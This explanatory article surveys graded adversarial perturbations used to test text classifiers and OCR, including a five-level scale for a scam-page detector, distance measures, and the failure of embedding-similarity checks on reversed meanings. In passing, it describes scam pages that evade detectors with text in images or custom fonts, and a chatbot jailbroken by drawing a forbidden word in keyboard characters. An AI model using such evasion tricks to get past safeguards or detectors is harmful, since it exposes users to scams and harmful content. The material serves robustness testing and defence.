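# Graded levels of adversarial text perturbation in tests of text classifiers and OCR

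## What is adversarial text, and why grade it by strength?

Adversarial text is text that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads or misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might write "netw0rk cust0mer", with zeros for the letter o, hoping that people will still read the words easily but the spam filter won't recognize them. Alterations range from one swapped letter to a reworded sentence to a string that hardly anyone could read. Researchers use them to find out how much a text can change before a system gets it wrong. Grading means sorting the alterations by how far they depart from the original and testing the system at each step. Each step is called a level for text and a severity for images, where the steps are amounts of blur or noise.

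### Classifiers, OCR and the chain between them

A text classifier assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", to a piece of text. Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline* divides the process into three steps. First, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model then uses those numbers to compute a score for every possible label. The last step converts the scores into something like probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the highest one. In the tutorial's example, the labels are "positive" and "negative", and the classifier labels "I hate this so much!" negative with a final score of 0.9995.

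The tokeniser works from a fixed vocabulary, so a common word often becomes a single token. As Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) explain in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, changing one letter makes the tokeniser split the word differently, usually into several fragments that have little to do with the original word. A typo that a person barely notices can therefore change the model's input substantially.

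Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of text into a string of characters. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) sorts current systems into traditional engines, such as the open-source Tesseract, general vision-language models (which take in images and produce text), and vision-language models specialised for OCR. Traditional engines still do well on easy material. Tesseract got about three words in a thousand wrong on clean English documents, though it got 40% wrong on Korean. Vision-language models transcribe by generating text, and *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) notes that they bring strong expectations about language to the task. They can therefore produce a wrong word that looks sensible.

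When the text sits in a screenshot or a scan, the two systems run one after the other: OCR produces a string and the classifier labels the string. King, Ozen and colleagues (2025), in *PP3D*, built a chain of this kind to catch web pages that trick visitors into harmful actions, for instance with fake virus warnings or fake prize draws. They could have taken the text from the page's code, but scammers often hide it there. Some put the key phrases into pictures. Others use a custom font that displays "Allow" on the screen while the code holds meaningless characters. So the detector, a browser extension, starts from what the visitor sees:

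1. It takes a screenshot and scales it to 960 by 540 pixels.
2. It cuts the image into four horizontal strips, runs Tesseract on each, and joins the resulting text.
3. A small language model turns the text into 128 numbers, and an image network turns the screenshot into 576.
4. A final network computes two scores from all 704 numbers, one for "harmless" and one for "malicious", and the higher score decides.

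An attacker can interfere with this chain by changing the page's wording, or by changing its pixels so that OCR returns the wrong string. In the second case, the language model receives the string with no sign that it is wrong.

The harm an OCR error does to later tasks depends on where it falls. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) compared two OCR set-ups that supplied text to a system answering questions about blurred images. The set-up with the lower character error rate (0.42 against 0.46) led to fewer correct answers (42.83% against 57.50%). According to the paper, this is because losing a product name or a number does much more harm than misspelling peripheral text.

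### Perturbations, random and adversarial

A perturbation is a change that a tester or attacker makes to an input to see whether the output changes. It can be random, as when a program replaces letters by chance to imitate typos. It is adversarial when a person or search procedure picks the change because it makes the model fail. Random noise gives an idea of how a system copes with ordinary errors in text, whereas an adversarial search looks for the worst case and may find a failure that random changes would almost never reveal.

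*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which a classifier correctly labelled as negative. When "film" was changed to "films", the classifier labelled the review as positive.

The change to "films" is a label-preserving edit, meaning that it doesn't change the correct answer. If an edit did change the correct answer, a different output would not be evidence of an error, because the model *should* change its answer too. Edits that keep the meaning usually keep the label, but Morris and colleagues point out an exception. When the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

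Tests also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. King and colleagues used white-box attacks on the images and black-box attacks on the text.

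An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer. The two are equivalent for a spam filter with two labels, but in OCR, garbling a word is much easier than making the software return a chosen other word.

The unit that changes can be a character, a word, a sentence or a pixel:

| Unit | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character | network customer | netw0rk cust0mer |
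| Word | Great character interaction. | Gargantuan character interaction. |
| Sentence | Call us now to remove the virus. | The virus will stay until you ring us. |
| Pixel | brightness 120 on a scale of 0 to 255 | brightness 128 |

*Modeling the Attack* (2025) arranges the three text units in a hierarchy of scope and complexity, with sentence-level rewriting as the most sophisticated. This hierarchy doesn't work as a scale of strength, because the size of the unit is a poor guide to how much has changed for a reader. A complete paraphrase can leave the meaning intact, while deleting one letter can change it completely, as in the *Fall of Giants* (2021) example where "I hate you" becomes "I ate you".

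### What a curve adds to a single figure

Testing at several strengths is easiest to understand with images, because strength can be expressed as a single number. This number, the pixel budget ε, is the largest change a test allows to any pixel, as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. King and colleagues used budgets from 2/255, where people can barely see the noise, to 32/255, where they can see it clearly.

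Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, illustrate such a series of tests with a small experiment. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and attacked it with two white-box methods. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves each pixel one step in the direction that increases the network's error. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps (20 here) and stays within the same budget. The budgets are on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness, so 0.10 is about 26/255.

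| ε | Accuracy under FGSM (%, rounded) | Accuracy under PGD (%, rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no attack) | 99 | 99 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 95 | 94 |
| 0.10 | 85 | 75 |
| 0.15 | 60 | 32 |
| 0.20 | 28 | 6 |
| 0.30 | 2 | under 1 |

Testing at only one strength can mislead even when the measurement is correct. This network would seem fairly robust at 0.05 and worthless at 0.30. Testing across the full range shows that its accuracy starts to drop seriously somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10, and that under PGD it then falls 43 percentage points between 0.10 and 0.15. The choice of attack also matters, since at 0.15 the network's measured accuracy is almost twice as high under the weaker attack as under the stronger one.

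"Robustness is a function, not a point", as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) put it in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Their definition goes through the smallest perturbation that makes the model err on each input. If δ*(x) is that perturbation for input x, and D is the set of test inputs, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\lVert \delta^{*}(x)\rVert > \varepsilon\,\right]$$

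or in words, the share of inputs on which the model still gives the right answer after any change of size up to ε. In practice nobody knows δ*(x) exactly. An attack finds *some* perturbation that works, a smaller one may exist, and so a measured curve tends to flatter the model.

Two models' curves can also cross, so that which model is better depends on ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from a popular benchmark's standard ε, all ten of the models they ranked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, shifted by at least two places in the ranking.

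*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommended plotting accuracy against perturbation size and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, because an attack that still fails with no limit on the change must contain a mistake. But *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers from leading conferences gave results for only one perturbation size.

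A model's curve doesn't show whether people can still read the text. An attacker can exploit a classifier that fails on text any reader can follow. The failure matters much less if it happens only on text that readers can't follow either, at least for a scam, which needs its victims to understand the message. So a test needs some check, at each strength, that people can still read the input.

Accuracy is sometimes the wrong measure to plot. A scam detector checks far more harmless pages than scams, and users will switch it off if it keeps raising false alarms. The usual measure is therefore the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful items the detector catches when its threshold lets it flag 1% of harmless ones. King and colleagues tested on 500 harmless and 500 scam pages, so the threshold allows five false alarms and sits just below the fifth-highest score among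 the harmless pages. On unaltered pages their detector caught over 99% of the scams, missing fewer than five. Fixing the false positive rate makes results at different strengths comparable, though with 500 harmless pages the threshold depends on a handful of them.

### Why text has no equivalent of ε

Pixel values are practically continuous, so an attacker can change thousands of them by amounts too small to see. Text is discrete, and the smallest possible edit is a whole character. To adapt an example from *Fall of Giants*, an attacker cannot add a small amount to the word "dog". As a result, according to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and the gradient methods that find damaging pixel changes cannot be applied directly to words.

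Researchers want to limit how far an altered text may stray from the original. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) describes the usual method as choosing a stand-in measure of distance and requiring it to stay below a threshold. The result depends on which measure is chosen. If distance is the number of changed characters, "I ate you" is almost identical to "I hate you", while a faithful paraphrase is very distant. NIST cites an extreme case in which a chatbot refused a harmful request in plain English but answered it when people drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The two requests had the same meaning but were very far apart by character count.

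Even a plain percentage can mislead, because the same rate can do very different damage depending on what is corrupted. Tao and colleagues randomly corrupted text at 13 rates from 0 to 50% and tested nine models that score the similarity of two sentences. They fitted the models' scores to the curve e^(−kε), where ε is here the share of words or characters affected. For deleted words, k was about 1.5, so the models keep roughly 86% of their score when a tenth of the words are missing. For replaced characters, k ran from 5.68 to 8.70, so they keep only 42% to 57% when a tenth of the characters are changed. Part of the gap is arithmetic, since changing one character in ten affects about four in ten five-letter words. The tokeniser widens the gap by breaking up the affected words.

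Text changes can't be invisible in the way that pixel changes can. Morris and colleagues observe that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so an attacker can only hope that readers won't notice or won't mind. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, asked people to compare original reviews with versions altered by TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms. On a scale from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"), only 17% of the altered film reviews and 10% of the altered customer reviews got a 1. The changed words appeared in colour, which probably made the judges stricter than ordinary readers, but these percentages are still low for an attack meant to preserve meaning.

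Results from a single strength are as hard to interpret for text as for images. Hummel and colleagues also trained a spam classifier and tried mild, fixed changes on a few messages, such as "URG3NT" for "URGENT", extra spaces, and a polite closing phrase. None of the messages they tried went from spam to not-spam. That is reassuring about careless misspellings, but they did not search for the changes most likely to work, and the result doesn't show what a heavier rewrite would do. Testing heavier rewrites requires a definition of "heavier". King and colleagues defined five levels in words, from typo-like noise to text whose meaning has broken down. Somewhere along a scale like that, the original label may stop being correct.

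## What are the five levels, and how else can text be graded?

King and colleagues defined their five levels to test whether an attacker could get a scam page past their detector by interfering with its OCR step. Earlier research had shown that small changes to an image can make OCR software misread words, jumble them or even return a word with the opposite meaning. King and colleagues imitated the result of such an attack by altering the text that Tesseract had extracted from the screenshots, rather than attacking Tesseract itself. The levels therefore describe the text that the classifier receives, and a visitor to the page could still see the original words.

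The paper defines the levels as follows:

1. Minor character noise that resembles typos or OCR errors.
2. Light paraphrase or synonyms on top of the noise, with the overall meaning kept.
3. Misleading insertions or reordering that change part of the meaning.
4. Inversion of the meaning through antonyms, flipped sentiment or false claims.
5. Heavy distortion of both characters and meaning, until the meaning is obscure or breaks down.

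### How a language model wrote the five versions

King and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, write the altered texts. They sent it one text at a time with a prompt describing the five levels, and it returned all five labeled versions in a single call. The starting text was OCR output, so it could already contain misread words before level 1 added any.

The prompt doesn't specify how many edits to make at any level. It gives examples for level 1, such as swapping neighbouring letters, but the model had to decide how many letters to swap and how far to go at level 4. Requesting all five versions at once probably helps keep them in order of severity, because the model has the lighter versions in its context when it writes each heavier one. The versions therefore aren't independent, and if the model goes too far at level 2, it may change the text more at later levels too.

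In the body of the paper, antonyms first appear at level 4, but the prompt already allows them at level 3, along with misleading insertions and reordered phrases. The prompt is the better guide to what the texts contain, since gpt-4.1-mini received only the prompt. One antonym in a long web page changes part of the meaning, which fits level 3, but in a one-line text it can reverse the whole meaning, which makes the result hard to tell from level 4.

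The prompt is also vague about character noise. It mentions noise at levels 1, 2 and 5 but not at levels 3 and 4, so the model could keep or drop the typos at those levels. If it drops them, a level 3 text looks cleaner than a level 2 text.

The table applies the levels to a sentence from a film review. It is a constructed illustration, not output from gpt-4.1-mini.

| Level | Text | What changed |
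| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The film is a warm and funny story, and the two leads are excellent. | |
| 1 | The fi1m is a warm and fumny story, and the two leads are excel1ent. | Three wrong characters. |
| 2 | The m0vie is a warm and amusing tale, and both leads are excel1ent. | Synonyms join the noise. The opinion is the same. |
| 3 | Both leads are excellent, and the movie is a warm and amusing tale, though many viewers left early. | The clauses swap places, and an added remark casts doubt on the praise. |
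| 4 | The movie is a cold and tedious tale, and both leads are dreadful. | Antonyms turn the praise into criticism. The sentence reads perfectly well. |
| 5 | Teh flim c0ld nto wram tw0 dael dr3adfu1 yrots xcelnt nad | Scrambled letters and word order. A reader can pick out a few words but not the opinion. |

King and colleagues write that the scheme should worsen the model's performance step by step while the text stays plausible to a human reader. However, their level 5 prompt asks for text that is "hard to read or nonsensical", so the plausibility requirement can hold for the first four levels at most.

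### Two quantities on one scale

The scale mixes surface damage (how much the characters differ from the original) with change of meaning. Level 1 does a little surface damage. Level 2 does more but hardly changes the meaning. Level 3 starts to change the meaning, and level 4 changes it much more, although King and colleagues counted only slightly more changed characters at level 4 than at level 3. Level 5 does heavy surface damage, but how much it changes the meaning is uncertain, because the prompt accepts a meaning that is either obscured or completely inverted.

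The five levels thus follow a bent path through the graph and miss two of its corners. One corner contains small edits that reverse the meaning, such as "The film is *not* a warm and funny story", which adds four characters, counting the space, about as many as level 1 changed in the table. The opposite corner contains complete rewrites that keep the meaning. A detector could do well at all five levels and still fail on either kind of text.

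If a detector does worse at level 4 than at level 3, the change in meaning is the likely cause. If it does even worse at level 5, the cause could be the garbled characters, the lost meaning or both.

Heavier edits tend to lose more meaning, but the amount of surface change alone is a poor guide to whether a text keeps its meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a tool for altering text in controlled ways, compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts. A language model judged whether the two texts in each pair meant the same, and surface change was measured by edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the texts relative to their length. The correlation between edit distance and shared meaning was −0.37, where −1 would mean that more surface change always went with less shared meaning.

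Other researchers have built scales that stay close to one axis. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) also uses five levels: character noise, word changes, syntax changes, full paraphrase, and "rambling", which adds irrelevant remarks before or after the text. All five are supposed to keep the meaning, so the scale runs along the bottom of the graph. The paper used it to test routers, programs that choose which of several language models answers a question. A router should send a reworded question to the same model as the original. On one of the paper's two benchmarks, every router did this about equally often at all five levels.

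Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, built a scale that runs almost straight up. They wanted to know whether automatic fact-checking scores fall as an answer becomes less accurate, so they needed answers with more and more errors but equally fluent wording. Their procedure starts with a correct answer and works like this:

1. A language model paraphrases the answer. This is version A0, which contains no errors.
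2. A parser picks out the facts in it, such as names, dates and quantities, and the procedure drops those that already appear in the question.
3. A language model ranks the remaining facts by importance, and the procedure divides the top ones into four groups, each with a mixture of more and less important facts.
4. A language model falsifies one more group at each step, which produces versions A1 to A4.

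One of their examples answers the question of which country the United States won its independence from. At A1, the date of the Declaration of Independence moves from July 4 to August 5, 1776. At A2, the year becomes 1781. British rule does not become Spanish rule until A4. The first three levels contain increasing numbers of false statements, but each still answers the question correctly. The size of a change in meaning therefore depends on what the reader or the classifier needs from the text, so "change of meaning" is not a single quantity either.

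### Grading by counting, by unit and by catalogue

Many tests grade perturbations by the fraction of the text that changes instead of using verbal definitions. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) uses a single setting between 0 and 1 to control how likely each token is to be corrupted, for instance by a typo or a deletion. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) grades typos by the share of characters altered, synonym substitutions by the share of words replaced, and irrelevant insertions by the length of the added text relative to the whole. A fraction is easy to reproduce and works for texts of any length.

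A fraction doesn't control what the edits do, as Tao and colleagues found with deleted words and replaced characters. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six kinds of change to encyclopaedia text at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%, and measured how much the continuation written by GPT-2, an early language model, differed from the one it wrote for the clean text. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the scores were:

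| Kind of change | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Replacing 5% of the characters altered the output as much as a 50% rate of synonym replacement.

The choice of replacement also matters, so two tests can match in kind of edit, rate and position and still differ in strength. Chan and colleagues compared random token replacements with replacements selected by a search to increase the model's error. Both kinds changed the same positions, but the selected ones disrupted the model more.

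Another problem with a fixed number of edits is that its effect depends on the length of the text. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) used 15 kinds of character and word changes at two intensities, 4 edits and 16 edits. Its example question, "What is the capital of France?", has 30 characters, so 16 character edits could affect more than half of it. In a web page of 3,000 characters, 16 edits would affect about half a percent. Ayadi and colleagues cap word edits at the length of the text, so the question, which has six words, gets 6 word edits at the higher intensity instead of 16. Fixed numbers make sense when the texts are all about the same length, or when each edit takes the attacker effort or money.

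Grading by unit (character, word or sentence) shows what kind of unit was edited but not how much of the text changed, since one typo and a hundred typos are both character-level. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a token level and notes that one adversarial text can combine several units. The scale of King and colleagues doesn't fit this scheme, because levels 2 and 5 each combine character noise with changes to words.

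A named catalogue of perturbations gives testers the most control over how text is altered, but the least information about which changes are stronger. Tran lists 68 perturbations in 11 families, each with a fixed name and settings. The rule-based ones always return the same output for the same input and settings, so two laboratories can test the same altered text. But the catalogue isn't ordered by strength, so it doesn't show whether doubled spaces are a stronger change than swapped synonyms.

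Tran presents the perturbations as meaning-preserving, apart from a few marked exceptions. The judging model rated the meaning as preserved in every pair with changed formatting, but in only 74% of the pairs with word-level changes. More encouragingly, an earlier user study in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) concluded that only a few of the methods it tested needed monitoring to keep their output meaningful.

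A scale in words can express changes such as "add a misleading remark" or "reverse the claim", which none of the counting schemes can. That is a good reason to use one, as King and colleagues did, but the amount of change then depends on how the language model interprets the words.

### Does a language model deliver the strength requested?

Light changes usually preserve a text's meaning. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a language model wrote typo versions and paraphrases, and a judging model compared 50 of each with the originals. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means identical intent and information, the typo versions averaged 4.94 and the paraphrases 5.00.

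Individual texts can still fail to match their level. *When is Routing Meaningful?* used a separate prompt for each level, and one of its published examples starts from a question about relieving "the pain of a sore throat". The level 3 version should change only the syntax, but it shortens this phrase to "the pain of a sore", which changes the meaning.

Heavier requests are less reliable. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, asked language models to polish texts that people had written, and told them exactly how many words to edit. They then measured the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the different words in the two texts that occur in only one of them. If a model replaces a share *p* of the words with new ones, and no word occurs twice, this distance should be

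$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The second column below gives that value, and the other two give what Saha and Feizi measured.

| Share of words to edit | Distance if the model complied | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 35% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

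For both models, a larger request always led to a larger average change, but the top of the scale is badly compressed. By the same formula, GPT-4o replaced only about 27% of the words when the prompt asked for 75%. Repeated words in real texts lower the expected distance, but probably not by half. Saha and Feizi also discarded texts whose meaning had drifted too far, but 293 of GPT-4o's 300 texts at 75% passed that filter, so it can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the prompt also told the models to keep the meaning, which is hard to do while changing three words in four.

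Requests in words, which are closer to what King and colleagues used, have a different problem, which is that the same wording can produce changes of different sizes in different models. When Saha and Feizi asked for "extremely minor" polishing, GPT-4o changed the text more than Llama did, with an average distance of 0.20 versus 0.09. When they asked for "major" polishing, GPT-4o changed it less, at 0.62 versus 0.69. With another model, the five-level prompt might well produce levels in the same order but with different gaps between them.

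*MixDetect* (2026) examined the same collection of polished texts individually and found a correlation of 0.58 between the requested degree of polishing and the estimated amount of editing, so neighbouring degrees overlap a lot. Stronger requests mainly led the models to edit more of the text, and had less effect on how heavy each edit was. In *Beemo* (2024), a prompt meant to limit how much two models edited instead raised the edited share by up to 15%.

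Those studies asked for different amounts of editing while keeping the meaning intact. The evidence is mixed for requests to change the meaning. Gharsallah and colleagues had an expert write A0 to A4 versions for 20 questions, and two evaluators blindly compared them with the automatic versions. They rated 85% of the pairs as ties, so the language model did about as well as the expert at producing a given level. However, the model's task was much more tightly defined than "aggressively alter meaning", because the procedure had already chosen which facts to falsify.

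*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) examines a looser request, used in an existing collection of tests, for gpt-4o-mini to write a mistaken version of one step in a chain of reasoning. The testers expected the mistake to change the final answer. Le and colleagues rated the mistakes from 0 (doesn't interfere with the reasoning) to 3 (clearly shifts support to another answer). In every dataset, more than half scored 0 or 1. For most of the models whose reasoning gpt-4o-mini had altered, fewer than 10% scored 3. The original tests would have counted a model as failing if it kept its answer after a mistake that scored 0 or 1, even though keeping the answer was not an error.

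They propose rating each text after a model has written it, and grouping the texts by that rating instead of by the request. A language model can do the rating, since its scores correlated at about 0.89 with those of a human annotator. Two human annotators also agreed well with each other, and their disagreements were often about changes of strength 1 or 2. The middle of a scale can be more ambiguous than its ends, and the middle of the five-level scale is where the meaning starts to change. King and colleagues don't describe sorting texts by a later rating. Their script saved each version under the label that gpt-4.1-mini had given it, and they checked the levels by their averages.

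## How is the strength of a perturbation measured?

King and colleagues checked their levels with three measures: Levenshtein distance, which counts changed characters; ROUGE-L, which compares words; and embedding similarity, which is supposed to compare meanings. They applied all three to the same 1,000 texts at every level and averaged the results. A program can compute such measures for thousands of texts in minutes, but which of two changes counts as larger often depends on the measure.

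### Counting changed characters

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. A program finds it by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of string a and the first j characters of string b, then

$$d(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} d(i-1,j) + 1 \\ d(i,j-1) + 1 \\ d(i-1,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] \end{cases}$$

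with d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. The first line deletes a character, the second inserts one, and the third pairs the two characters, which costs 1 if they differ and nothing if they are the same. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "flim" for "film", counts as two edits, though a typist would call it one slip.

The character error rate (CER) is the same count divided by the length of the correct text. If S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of characters in the correct text, then

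$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

In an example from OCR-D, a German project on digitising historical prints, OCR software read the word "ſind", printed with the old long s, as "fmd". Correcting it takes three edits, and the word has four letters, so the character error rate (CER) is 0.75.

Despite its name, CER isn't a percentage of anything, and it can exceed 1. Suppose a button says "Allow" and the software returns "Allow notifications". It has read every letter of the button correctly but added 14 characters, so the CER is 14/5, or 2.8. HIPE-eval, which ran an OCR competition in April 2026, avoided this by using a match error rate as its main measure:

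$$\text{cMER} = \frac{S + D + I}{H + S + D + I}$$

H is the number of characters the software got right. This rate always lies between 0 and 1, and for the button it is 14/19, or 0.74.

### Comparing words and vectors

ROUGE-L was originally a way to score automatic summaries against summaries that people had written. It looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, although other words may stand in between. If that sequence has L words, and the two texts have m and n words, then L/m and L/n are the shares of each text that the sequence covers. The F1 score combines the two shares into

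$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2L}{m + n}$$

The similarity score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. A word with one wrong letter counts as a different word. Word order also affects the score, so swapping the two halves of a sentence can halve the score without changing the sentence's meaning.

Embedding similarity works with vectors instead. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and its training is meant to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two texts, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

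$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The maximum score is 1. No fixed score means "unrelated", because each model spreads its scores differently. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) examined pairs of sentences that people had rated as dissimilar. Most models scored them between 0.2 and 0.8, but models in the E5 family scored them between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.8 therefore means little without the name of the model. King and colleagues used a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

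Even in a short sentence, the counting measures can diverge widely from the change in meaning. The original sentence in this example is "The film is good", which has four words and 16 characters. The values in the CER column are calculated as if OCR software had returned each altered text.

| Altered text | Levenshtein distance | CER | ROUGE-L F1 | Is the opinion the same? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
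| The film is go0d | 1 | 0.06 | 0.75 | Yes |
| The film is not good | 4 | 0.25 | 0.89 | No |
| I enjoyed this movie | 14 | 0.88 | 0 | Yes |

By ROUGE-L, the negation is closer to the original than either the paraphrase or the sentence with one wrong character, because it keeps all four original words. The faithful paraphrase is the furthest away by every measure in the table. A scale of strength based on ROUGE-L would put the only sentence that reverses the opinion at the weak end.

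Embedding similarity doesn't depend on exact words, but it can still rate a sentence as closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao used nine embedding models to compare "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight models gave the negation the higher score, in one case 0.94 against 0.82, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

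### Do the five levels get steadily stronger?

These are the averages that King and colleagues measured:

| Level | Levenshtein distance | ROUGE-L F1 | Embedding similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34 | 0.940 | 0.931 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.753 | 0.934 |
| 3 | 195 | 0.684 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 212 | 0.600 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 274 | 0.124 | 0.264 |

The conclusion that perturbation strength "increases consistently with each level" is correct for Levenshtein distance and ROUGE-L. Embedding similarity should fall as perturbation gets stronger, but it rises by 0.003 between levels 1 and 2. That difference is so small that it probably means nothing, but the number of changed characters more than quadruples over the same step. A likely explanation is that a typo breaks a word into fragments that the embedding model represents poorly, whereas a synonym is an ordinary word with a similar vector. At level 1,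 then, embedding similarity probably reflects damaged spelling more than any change of meaning.

The steps between levels are also very uneven. Counted in characters, the largest step is from level 1 to level 2, and level 4 adds only 17 edits to level 3. By embedding similarity, about three quarters of the total fall from 1 to 0.264 happens between levels 4 and 5. A plot of a detector's results against level number spaces the levels evenly, even though the step from 3 to 4 is very different in size from the step from 4 to 5.

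Level 4 has a surprisingly high average similarity of 0.815, given that the prompt asked for the meaning to be aggressively altered. Similarity falls by 0.069 from level 3 to level 4, the same drop as from the original text to the typos of level 1. The embedding model may respond only weakly to reversed meanings, or gpt-4.1-mini may have reversed only some of the claims on each page. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations, and King and colleagues don't report how much individual texts varied.

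Finally, the Levenshtein distances aren't divided by text length, so they are as hard to interpret as any fixed number of edits. Long pages also dominate the average, because changing a tenth of the characters takes 300 edits in a page of 3,000 characters and ten in a pop-up of 100. The order of the levels isn't affected, since all five rows use the same 1,000 originals. But 150 edits in this table represents the same strength as 150 edits in another test only if the texts are about the same length.

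### Why embedding similarity stays high when the meaning reverses

Some software uses embedding similarity to decide, without human review, whether two texts mean the same thing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited several such checks. A widely used grading tool marks an answer correct if its similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. A "drift guard" in one deployed system compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the similarity is below 0.60. A cutoff chosen for one embedding model may not suit another, but a text with the average level 4 score would pass both checks.

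Frias tested the drift guard on 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning, and it flagged none of them. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and had a similarity score of 0.9608. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, well above the cutoff.

A different cutoff wouldn't have fixed the guard. Frias also tested 15 faithful rewrites, and their scores, from 0.869 to 0.993, all fell within the range of the harmful ones. Even with a cutoff chosen after seeing the right answers, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on harmful and on faithful rewrites, where guessing gives 0.5) never exceeded 0.58. The guard did worse on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity than on plain negations. In one of the two test sets, every weakened instruction scored as closer to its original than any faithful rewrite did.

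Frias explains that reversing an instruction usually takes only one word, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the original words. In Frias's texts, about 72% of the different words in an original and its reversal typically appeared in both, compared with about 6% for an original and a full restatement. If the score mainly reflects shared wording, reversals will score as closer to the original than restatements, as in the film example.

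To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each original sentence, crossing same or opposite meaning with high or low word overlap. Applied to the film sentence, the design would look like this:

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning | This film is good | I enjoyed this movie |
| Opposite meaning | The film is not good | I hated every minute |

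Frias tested nine set-ups, built from seven embedding models, on 80 pairs made from ten original sentences for each of two tasks. The results are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the pair with the same meaning always scores lower.

Comparing only the top right cell with the bottom left one gives the result that ordinary writing would produce. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task and at most 0.04 in the other five, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. When Frias compared same and opposite meanings *within* each column, so that the overlap was equal, the AUROC rose to between 0.440 and 0.815. In the most direct comparison, between reversals and paraphrases that each shared about 72% of the words,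 the two strongest models reached 0.79 to 0.90. The model in the deployed guard stayed at chance in the within-column test.

So some embedding models do detect a reversal, but wording also affects the score. The best cutoffs for texts with high and low overlap differed by 0.11 to 0.56, and a check with a single cutoff can't adjust for that difference. To correct for this, Frias tried a rule that uses both similarity and word overlap. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on one set of texts and 0.533 on another set written separately, because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. Switching the guard to one of the strongest models failed on both sets.

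Frias at first believed that reversals moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times less than restatements did, in all 180 comparisons, but dropped the claim after noticing that the two groups differed in word overlap. With overlap held equal, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

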